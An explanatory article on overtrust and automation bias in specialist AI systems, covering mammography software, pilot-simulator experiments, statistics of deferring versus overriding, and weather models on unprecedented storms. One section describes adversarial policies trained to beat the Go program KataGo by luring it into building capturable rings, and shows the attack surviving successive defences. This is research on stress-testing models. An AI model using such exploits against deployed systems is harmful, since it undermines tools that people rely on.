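# Overtrust in specialist AI systems whose outputs humans cannot check

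## What it means to trust a specialist system too much

A specialist system is software built for one narrow task, such as marking suspicious areas on an X-ray, predicting the shape of a protein or choosing a move in a board game. Some of these systems are as accurate as the trained people who use them, or more so, which gives users good reason to accept the output most of the time. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Many of the terms used to discuss it come from research on aircraft cockpits and control rooms, though many of the people who now face the problem work in hospitals and laboratories.

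Breast screening shows how the problem arises. A radiologist sees nothing wrong on a mammogram, but the software has marked one small area as suspicious. If she recalls the woman for further tests, a biopsy can show whether the area is cancerous, though a woman who may well be healthy faces some anxious weeks. If she dismisses the mark, nobody takes a biopsy, and a missed tumour would be found only at the next screening round or as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next is due. That can take years, and even then people may disagree about whether the tumour was visible on the old image.

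If a radiologist recalls a woman because the software marked her image falsely, the radiologist has made an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong suggestion. If the mark is right and the radiologist dismisses it, the error is underreliance, the rejection of correct output, and the patient may be much worse off for it. The software can also miss a tumour, and the radiologist may then miss it too because she takes the unmarked image as a sign that all is well. Researchers call this an error of omission.

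Someone who trusts the software exactly as much as she should can still make any of these errors. Suppose, to use invented but plausible figures, that six of every thousand women screened have cancer. The software flags five of the six (a sensitivity of 83%) and correctly clears nine in ten of the healthy women (a specificity of 90%). It will then flag about 99 healthy women along with the five who have cancer. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a flag will usually be wrong. Recalling her may still be sensible, because a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm, and in that case the radiologist's deference is justified. It becomes overtrust if she treats the flag as a diagnosis, or if she stops searching unflagged images because the software has already analyzed them.

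On the same figures, someone who dismisses every mark will be right about 95% of the time, which is why underreliance is so easy to fall into. In a 1997 review that set much of the terminology, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and underuse "disuse", and they traced disuse largely to false alarms. Designers often set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is, and users learn to ignore the alarms. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, a 2002 chapter, treats both as results of the same error, in which people misjudge the value of the machine and of the manual method. On that view, a radiologist who wrongly overrules the software has made as much of a mistake as one who follows a wrong output, so it makes little sense to count only the second kind.

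### What it costs to check

How much damage overtrust does depends on how much time, money or skill it takes to find out whether an output is right. When a spell-checker underlines a word, the writer can check it at a glance. Checking the AI's reading of the mammogram means calling the woman back for more images and perhaps a needle biopsy, and the radiologist has to decide whether to order these before she knows the answer. A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure by measuring the real one, but that is the work the prediction was supposed to save.

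Some people have to act on output that they cannot judge at all. For example, a nurse in a diabetes clinic may work with software that grades photographs of the retina, which she has never learned to read. She must either refer the patient or send him home. An eye specialist could check the image in a few minutes, but none is there. Whether anyone can check an output therefore depends on who has to act on it and when, as well as on the output itself.

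People often confuse these situations, which makes the usual advice to "verify before acting" less useful. It is good advice for the writer, but for the radiologist it amounts to recalling every patient the software flags, and the nurse has no way to follow it.

### Automation bias and its origin in aviation

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues introduced the phrase in a study of pilots flying a simulator, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) recount in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*. Linda Skitka, who worked with Mosier, then tested whether the automation caused the errors or people would have missed things anyway. Her final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment.

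Eighty undergraduates performed tasks modelled on flying an airliner. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, reported each time they passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right, so they could check the aid by looking at another part of the screen. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for six others.

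Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted them. Only one participant made none of these errors of commission, and nearly a quarter made all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. The gain came entirely from the 88 events on which the aid worked, where students with it got about 83 right and the others about 72. By subtraction, on the twelve events where the aid failed, students who had it got between five and six right, while the others got almost all of them. Anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded, correctly, that the aid was worth having, but would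 have missed how much worse students with the aid did when it failed.

The students also underrated the aid. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. They still relied on it too much in the same session, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people follow machines because they think too well of them. It fits better with a distinction drawn in 2004. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with workload, time and self-confidence affecting whether one leads to the other. Strictly speaking, "overtrust" names the attitude, but reliance is what harms a patient or a passenger and what an experimenter can count.

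The participants were students earning course credit, nothing was at stake, and the aid failed far more often than a good specialist system would, so we can infer little from the results about how often a radiologist will err. The results do show that easy checking is not enough to prevent overtrust, because people may not check. The experiment did not test the harder case of a radiologist who, unlike the participants, has no second instrument that is always right.

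### Is it complacency?

Complacency is an older explanation for such errors. The word suggests a contented operator who has stopped looking, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed on what it means or how to measure it. Skitka rejected complacency as a general trait, and her comparison supports her, because the students without the aid caught nearly all of the same events.

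Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the evidence and proposed that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention. In their account, complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They found that automation bias also affects experts, and teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead distinguish the two by the type of automation failure, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice revealing complacency. The terminology has not settled, and "omission" and "commission" are safer terms because they describe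 what someone did without assuming a theory of why.

Another reason to be careful with "complacency" is that the word blames the user. Alberdi and colleagues raise this objection based on their research on an earlier generation of mammography software. Its designers meant the prompts only to draw the reader's eye to an area, and left the judgement to the reader. Earlier studies had found that on average the prompts either helped or made no difference. The new analysis found that they reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others. These effects could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the tool.

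Software could mislead even a reader who distrusts it. Alberdi and colleagues propose that this can happen in borderline cases. A reader working alone who sees a faint, doubtful feature recalls the woman for more tests as a precaution. With the software available, she waits to see whether a prompt appears and lets the feature go when none does, so she has raised her threshold for recall without deciding to. False prompts could also cause errors even if she doesn't defer to the software at all. They take time to explain away, which leaves her less time and attention for the rest of the image, and she may miss a tumour there even if the software marked it correctly. Telling this reader to be more sceptical would be useless and might make things worse, because she would spend even longer on the prompts.

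Much of the early work on automation bias studied people who were juggling several tasks, but the bias also appears in people doing a single task. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that this suggests features of the task itself, such as how hard the output is to verify, may also contribute. Their experiment uses a measure now common in medicine, the "negative consultation", in which a clinician gives a correct answer alone and then abandons it for a wrong one from the system. Among 28 pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images, this happened about 7% of the time, though the experts' results improved overall. The measure isolates commission errors, so it misses omissions and cases in which the AI reinforced an expert's own wrong answer.

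### Matching trust to reliability

As a remedy, Lee and See proposed that people's trust should match what the system can do. They give examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots failed to intervene as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

A system makes this matching easier if it is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. About 80 in 100 of the findings it scores at 80% should prove correct. Lee and See also apply the word to users, whose trust can be too high or too low for the system's capabilities. They add that getting the overall level right is not enough. Suppose some software is right on 99% of images of ordinary breast tissue and 70% of images of dense tissue, and one woman in ten has dense tissue. Its overall accuracy is about 96%.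 A radiologist who trusts it at 96% for every image is right on average, but she trusts it slightly too little on ordinary tissue and far too much on dense tissue. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity, because she trusts the system as a whole and ignores the differences between the things it does.

Trust should also change when circumstances change what the system can do, and this may be the hardest demand to meet. Engineers use the term distribution shift when the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner or a clinic begins to screen younger patients, the software may become less accurate while its output looks the same as before. If that happens, a radiologist who came to trust the software over years of good results now overtrusts it, even though her behaviour hasn't changed.

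### What "superhuman" has to mean

Systems are often called "superhuman". To establish this by measurement, a study must have the system and trained experts judge the same cases, settle the right answers by a reference standard independent of both, and find that the system's average accuracy is higher by more than chance would explain. If the "right answer" is an expert panel's verdict, every case in which the system is right and the panel wrong counts as an error by the system, so no result could show that it is better than the panel. Accuracy also depends on both detecting real cases and avoiding false alarms. Software that flagged every mammogram would have perfect sensitivity but would be worthless. A system that finds more cancers than radiologists do but also raises more false alarms may or may not be better overall.

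Many medical systems match experts without surpassing them. Rosbach and colleagues describe deep learning on measurement tasks in microscope images, such as counting dividing cells, as "on par with, or even exceeding" medical experts. An expert should give the software's disagreement about as much weight as a colleague's if it is only as good as she is, but defer to it more often if it is measurably better.

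Even then, the measurement is an average, which can hide uneven performance. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of general-purpose AI "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level mathematics questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. A narrow system may not be uneven in the same way, but it would be rash to assume, without testing, that a specialist system that succeeds on hard cases will also manage the easy ones.

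### What different kinds of evidence can show

How serious overtrust is in a given setting depends on how often the system errs, how often people accept its errors, and how much harm results. Hardly any study measures all three. Researchers can use probability theory to work out what follows from a given error rate, but they have to get the rate from another source. Those who search for a system's failures can prove that confident mistakes exist, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one, because they looked for the mistakes deliberately. Laboratory measurements give error rates for predicted proteins and materials, but only for those that someone chose to measure.

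Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice come closest to isolating the effect of the advice, because the experimenter controls when the system is wrong. However, the participants know they are in a study, and usually no patient is waiting. Screening trials involve real patients, but they compare whole ways of organising the work, so a good overall result can hide cases in which readers deferred to the system when they should not have. Interval cancers also take years to appear. Studies of skill loss are hard to interpret because much else in a clinic may change in the months after new software arrives.

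Accident reports reconstruct in detail how a crew came to believe a faulty instrument, but they cannot show how often such trust is misplaced, because nobody investigates the voyages on which the crew was right to believe the instrument. Tests of countermeasures are informative only if they count correct outputs that people rejected as well as wrong outputs that they accepted, because a measure that makes people distrust everything will also reduce overtrust. In experiments on supervising AI that is better than its supervisor, researchers generally pick questions whose answers they already know, so that they can score the results. A supervisor who really depended on the system would not have those answers.

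## Why deferring can be the best policy and still leave errors unchecked

Suppose a specialist system is much more accurate than an expert. Both judge the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and the system is wrong in 1% of them and the expert in 10%. Their errors are independent, so the expert is as likely to be wrong on a case the system gets wrong as on any other. These figures are invented.

The system makes 100 errors and the expert makes 1,000. Both are wrong in 10 cases, and since there are only two possible answers, they agree on the wrong one. Only the system is wrong in 90 cases, and only the expert in 990. They therefore disagree in 1,080 cases, and the system is right in 990 of them, or 11 out of 12.

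An expert who always overrides the system ends up with her own 1,000 errors, while one who always defers ends up with the system's 100. Each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so overriding selectively does better than always deferring only if more than half of her overrides are right. If she picks disagreements at random, about one in twelve will be. To be right more than half the time, she needs a warning sign that is more than eleven times as common in cases where the system alone is wrong as in cases where she alone is wrong. Even if a certain blur appeared in 60% of the cases where the system alone is wrong and only 5% of those where she alone is wrong, overriding whenever she saw it would fix 54 errors and create about 50.

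Deferring is therefore hard to beat, but it does nothing to find the 100 errors that remain. Suppose the expert could order an independent test for every disagreement. She would find 90 of the errors, with an average of twelve tests for each. The other ten are among the 8,920 cases where she and the system agree, and finding them would take an average of 892 tests each. Even testing only the disagreements is hard to keep up, because in eleven of every twelve tests she will learn that she should have deferred. It also requires her to reach her own answer before she sees the system's, since otherwise she may never notice that they disagree.

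### When both make the same mistakes

It is generous to assume that the expert's and the system's errors are independent. A faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for a radiologist to see and may be hard for software too, and a system trained on experts' labels can pick up their blind spots. The table keeps both error rates fixed and changes only how many of the system's 100 errors the expert shares.

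| | Independent errors | Many shared errors | Expert shares every system error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where both are wrong | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 1,080 | 980 | 900 |
| Disagreements in which the system is right | 990 | 940 | 900 |
| Wrong answers among agreed cases | 1 in 892 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 91 |

The more the expert's errors overlap with the system's, the stronger the case for deferring when they disagree, and the less their agreement shows that an answer is right. If the expert shares all of the system's errors, she would be wrong every time she overrode it, and testing every disagreement would find none of its mistakes. Someone who knew only the two error rates could not tell how much the errors overlap.

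### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The rule that more than half of overrides must be right holds only if all errors are equally bad. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, as in breast screening, the required share depends on whether the human is overriding a positive or a negative result from the AI.

Suppose half of the 10,000 patients are ill, and the system and the expert each have the same error rate for ill patients as for healthy ones. In 540 cases the expert suspects disease and the system clears the patient. Only 45 of those patients are ill. If she overrides the system every time, she finds all 45 but raises 495 false alarms, or eleven for each illness found. Overriding is therefore worse than deferring if the two errors are equally bad, but better if a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

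If only 100 of the 10,000 are ill, which is closer to screening, the system flags 198 people, half of them healthy. The expert would clear 99 of the 198, and about ten of those 99 are ill. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should overrule the system on all 99, even though it makes a tenth as many errors as she does. She should defer to its flags only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, which for cancer it may well be. When she suspects disease and the system does not, overriding it would produce more than 1,000 false alarms for each illness found. The system is still right in 990 of the 1,080 disagreements overall, but in only about ten of the 99 where it flags someone she would clear.

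A second opinion can be very informative when a disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags her, she has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. If the AI studied the same image as the doctor and made the same mistakes, its flag would add far less but look just as convincing.

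### Meehl and the broken leg

The discussion so far has treated the expert as little more than an error rate. Real experts also know things about particular cases, and many of them feel that this entitles them to overrule a formula. Psychologists have argued about whether it does since at least the 1940s. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinical prediction, in which someone weighs the facts about a person in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. In all of the roughly twenty comparisons Meehl had, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinician, even though many of the equations were far from the best possible.

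Later studies mostly agreed. Meehl reported in his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. But the advantage of formulas is often modest. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) gathered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall, with a 13% gain in the most stringent sample. That gap is far smaller than the tenfold one in the example above, and an expert needs much weaker evidence to overrule a formula that is only slightly better than she is.

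The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. His objection is reasonable, because that delinquent may differ from the rest in ways that matter. But an official who has to decide about hundreds of delinquents, and cannot tell which ones differ, will make fewer mistakes by relying on the 80% rate.

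Meehl's own exception is a case where a person can tell that a prediction should be overridden. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but she then learns that he has just broken his leg. She should drop the equation, because it has no term for broken legs and the injury settles whether he will go. A radiologist is in the same position if the software has only the image and she knows from the patient's notes that the spot it marked is a scar from an earlier operation.

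Broken legs are rare, however, and it is easy to mistake an ordinary disagreement for one. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with independent errors, suppose that in 20 cases the expert knows a decisive fact that shows the system to be wrong. If she overrides it in only those 20, the errors fall from 100 to 80. If she also overrides it in 60 ordinary disagreements, she will be right in about four and wrong in 56, and the total rises to about 132. She would have made fewer errors by deferring every time, even though she did know something the system lacked.

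### Can two opinions make a better one?

Deferring and overriding each discard one of the two judgements, but no rule for combining them is safe in general. Such a rule might average the expert's and the system's probabilities, or follow whichever party is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, even if both are perfectly calibrated. The only exceptions are rules that always follow the same party, or that switch to the other only when it is completely certain, which is close to Meehl's broken leg.

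A rule of following whichever party is more confident can produce more errors than following either one alone, as an invented example shows. In 200 cases, the expert gives a 90% chance of disease every time, and 180 of the patients are ill. The system gives a 20% chance to 20 of these patients, four of whom are ill, and about a 98% chance to the other 180, of whom 176 are ill. Both are calibrated. In the 20 disputed cases, the expert is more confident because 90% is further from an even chance than 20% is, but she is wrong in 16 of them. The rule therefore makes 20 errors, the same number as the expert, while the system alone makes eight. If another 200 cases are added with the roles reversed, the expert and the system each make 28 errors in total, and the rule makes 40.

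Calibration does not prevent this because it describes each party's record separately. The expert's 90% is accurate across all her cases but badly wrong in those where the system disagrees. Peng and colleagues note that the problem can disappear if the errors are independent, or if someone has collected data on who tends to be right when the two differ. Hospitals can rarely assume independent errors, and collecting the data requires a reference standard for many disputed cases. The theorem concerns guarantees, so a rule that fails in some possible situation may still work well in a real clinic.

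Amin and colleagues studied one way people combine opinions badly. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the penalty is the square of the error. There is a large pool of equally informative clues, each with independent, normally distributed noise. The person and the AI have each seen some of these clues, and each reports an average. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person has already seen.

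The person in the model knows exactly how accurate she and the AI each are. Her only mistake is correlation neglect: she treats the two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. If she and the AI have noticed the same shadow on a scan, she counts it twice.

The penalties depend on precision, which is one divided by the variance and so rises with accuracy. In the formulas, *p* is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* is the person's precision, *a* is the AI's and *λ* is the overlap. The average penalty is 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*p* + *a*) for the AI alone. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the penalty for a person who uses the AI but neglects the correlation is 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where the second term is the penalty added by the overlap. The table applies these formulas to a case with *p* = *h* = 1 and an overlap of 60%. Its last column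 is for a perfectly rational person, who allows for the shared evidence.

| Precision of the AI (person = 1) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Person with AI, perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The double-counting person does slightly worse with the weak AI than she does alone. When the AI is as good as she is, they do better together than either does alone. With the strongest AI, she would do better to accept its answer unchanged, because she makes its answer worse by mixing in evidence it has already used.

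The AI alone beats the double-counting pair once 2*λa*(*p* + *a*) is greater than *h*(*p* + *h* + *a*). In this example, that happens when the AI's precision exceeds about 1.21 times the person's. With an overlap of 25%, the threshold rises to about 2.56, because more of what the AI contributes is new to her. If the overlap exceeds 75%, the pair is never the best choice, and whichever of the two is more accurate should work alone.

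A perfectly rational person, by contrast, never does worse with access to the AI, always gains more from a better AI, and always does at least as well with its help as the AI does alone. Amin and colleagues therefore attribute the whole case for leaving the AI to work alone to the human's mistake in combining the evidence, and they suggest training and better interfaces to reduce that mistake. The rational person's advantage over the AI can be very small, though. In the bottom row her penalty is 0.397 against the AI's 0.400, and she has to know precisely how her evidence overlaps with the AI's to achieve it.

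The model is theoretical, and measuring the overlap in real work is left to future research. It also omits much of what makes overtrust a problem. In the model, the person never misjudges the AI's accuracy or stops looking at the evidence, and nobody can pay for a test that reveals the truth. Experiments are needed to find out how real pairs of people and systems perform. But the model does show that someone can judge both a system and herself accurately and still use the system's advice badly.

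### What a clean record proves

All these calculations assume that the system's error rate is known. Someone has to measure it, and that is difficult when the system is good, because errors are rare. Suppose a hospital checks 3,000 outputs against a reference standard and finds no errors. It still cannot conclude that the error rate is zero, because a system with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would get all 3,000 right about 5% of the time.

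By the statistical rule of three, if *n* checked cases contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases, which is (1 − *r*)ⁿ if the error rate is *r*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an *r* of very nearly 3/*n*. After 3,000 checks with no errors, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 wrong answers in a million. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 checks with no errors.

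An individual user's experience is much weaker evidence. A radiologist who has seen biopsies confirm 50 of the software's findings in a row can rule out only error rates above roughly 6%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would produce such a run three times in five. Her growing confidence is understandable and may be correct, but she cannot tell from 50 cases whether the system errs once in 100 cases or once in 10,000.

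The rule also assumes that the checked cases are a random sample of those the system will be used on, and that the check is reliable. Cases in which the expert merely agreed with the system do not count, because both may have been wrong. If only 30 of the 3,000 images came from women with breast implants, a perfect record on those 30 gives an upper limit of about 10% on the error rate for such women. Either limit may no longer hold after a distribution shift. Because 0.1% is an upper limit, someone who treats it as the likely error rate may reject output that deserves her trust.

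### Choosing the best of many

Some specialist systems score a long list of candidates, such as possible drugs or materials, and the user picks the one with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who consistently picks the option with the highest estimate should expect those options to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

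Suppose a chemist uses the system to choose among ten equally good compounds. The system's estimate for each is the true value plus normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so no single estimate is biased. But the chemist picks the compound with the highest estimate, which the noise has almost certainly raised. On average, that estimate overstates the compound's value by 1.54 standard deviations. The overstatement is 0.85 with three compounds and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about two with thirty, so searching more compounds makes the winning estimate less trustworthy.

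The result also holds when the compounds' true values differ. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen compound's estimate is at least as high as the truly best compound's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best compound's error. The best compound's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen compound's error averages zero or more.

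Real differences between the options reduce the overstatement, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They simulated three options whose true values lay one standard deviation apart and reported an average overstatement of 0.22, which they later corrected to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The chooser still finds the best option 73% of the time in that case. Errors that the estimates share also reduce the overstatement, because a mistake that raises every score equally gives no option an advantage.

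Taking the highest score can nevertheless be the right choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the chemist has no other information, no other compound is a better bet, but she would be wrong to believe the score itself. The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards what she would have expected before seeing it, and to pull noisier estimates further, which can change the ranking. Suppose compounds of this type have true values that average zero with a standard deviation of one. An estimate of 3.0 whose noise also has a standard deviation of one shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2.5 with half that noise shrinks to 2.0. The second compound is the better choice, and the first led only because uncertainty can let an option "leapfrog ahead", as titotal puts it in *The best cause will disappoint you*.

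The correction requires a reasonable idea of what values to expect, and Ben-Haim asks where that idea would come from. A company that runs many similar tests can get it from past results. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a method of this kind reduced bias in evaluations at Meta. A laboratory working on a new class of materials has no similar past results to learn from.

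The curse also affects the choice of system. Suppose a hospital tests ten products that are all 90% accurate, and each test result is off by about one percentage point. The winner will appear to be about 91.5% accurate. If the hospital's radiologists are 91% accurate, the hospital will probably conclude that the system it bought is better than they are, when it is slightly worse. Testing the winner again on fresh cases would remove this bias, because the new result played no part in the choice.

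## Rare, confident errors found by testing Go programs, weather models and image readers

A good average can hide poor results on one type of case, as in the earlier example of dense breast tissue. If the type is rare enough, the system can fail on it almost every time without anyone noticing. If it makes up one case in 1,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 random outputs would see only about three of them and would probably attribute the errors to chance. People usually find such a weakness only by searching for inputs that fool the system or by testing it separately on cases its training data lacked.

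### A Go program that misjudges rings

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the size of the search in "visits" per move, roughly the number of future positions the program examines.

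In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network about any position, but could not see the network's internal numbers. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This way of winning was close to a technicality, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games once the researchers added a rule against early passing.

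The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

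The adversary beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, but it is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a typical game that it lost this way. The estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the adversary captured the ring, so anyone relying on it would have had no useful warning.

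People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs.

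KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But the adversary began to win again after the researchers retrained it against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked newer versions and tried two defences of their own. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and the 27% figure from the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In every row, the attacker had trained for the purpose and won by capturing a ring.

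| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2023) | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| More such practice (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such practice (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| More such practice (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
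| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained an attacker to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to beat that attacker. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, compares this to the arms race in cybersecurity. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had practised against, but a new attacker often beat it with a slightly different ring. A human hardly notices the difference and can defend against either ring just as easily. The program seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

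One suspected cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods and might fail to recognise a large ring of stones. To test this, the researchers trained a strong program with a transformer, a type of network without that restriction, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistake.

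The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack is easy, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones too.

In Go, this failure requires an attacker. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo to analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Rejecting KataGo's verdicts on ordinary games because of the ring attack would be underreliance. But its record in those games doesn't show how reliable it is when an opponent picks positions to fool it. A player who knows about the flaw and sees a large ring on the board has a specific reason to overrule the program, similar to Meehl's broken leg.

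### Weather without precedent

A weather model can fail without any opponent, because the atmosphere sometimes does things that are missing from the model's training data. Conventional models solve equations for the motion of the air, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deleted strong storms from an AI model's training data, then tested it on storms stronger than any it had learned from. This imitated a "gray swan", a weather event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

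The researchers trained three versions of an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. The first version trained on all the data. For the second, they removed every snapshot with very low air pressure anywhere in the tropics. This cut about a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. The third, a control, lost the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The researchers trained five copies of each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

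All three versions did about equally well on ordinary weather and weaker storms. The version trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the full version, but it could not predict their strength. In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and none exceeded a moderate Category 3 over five days. When the researchers started that version from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken towards the range it was trained on.

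Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in these forecasts indicated they were wrong. A forecaster who relied on them would have made an error of omission, and the model's good record on everyday weather and storm tracks would have made her more likely to rely on them.

Two further versions were each trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These did much better in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Deep storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure but work differently, had not helped in the same way. The model needed a similar event somewhere in its training data, but the event's location mattered less.

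Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet and speculated that other AI models would behave similarly. The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to AI but still disputed. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models underestimated how often records would fall and by how much, especially for heat.

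Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models compared issue a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pulls the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 and 40 degrees are equally likely, the best forecast by that measure is 38. A single run of a physics-based model will give something like 36 or 40, so it looks better if the researcher scores only the days that reached 40.

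Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts representing the range of possible outcomes. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. In 2022, 39–45% of record temperatures over land were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI model from Google. The gap was smaller at weather stations, where 62–63% of records were above all the physics-based forecasts and 50–52% were above all the AI ones. When the researchers took ERA5 as the truth, the results were mixed. The study covers only one year and one variable, but *Beyond the record* (2026) also found that AI ensembles performed better for most of the variables it examined, even for values beyond local records.

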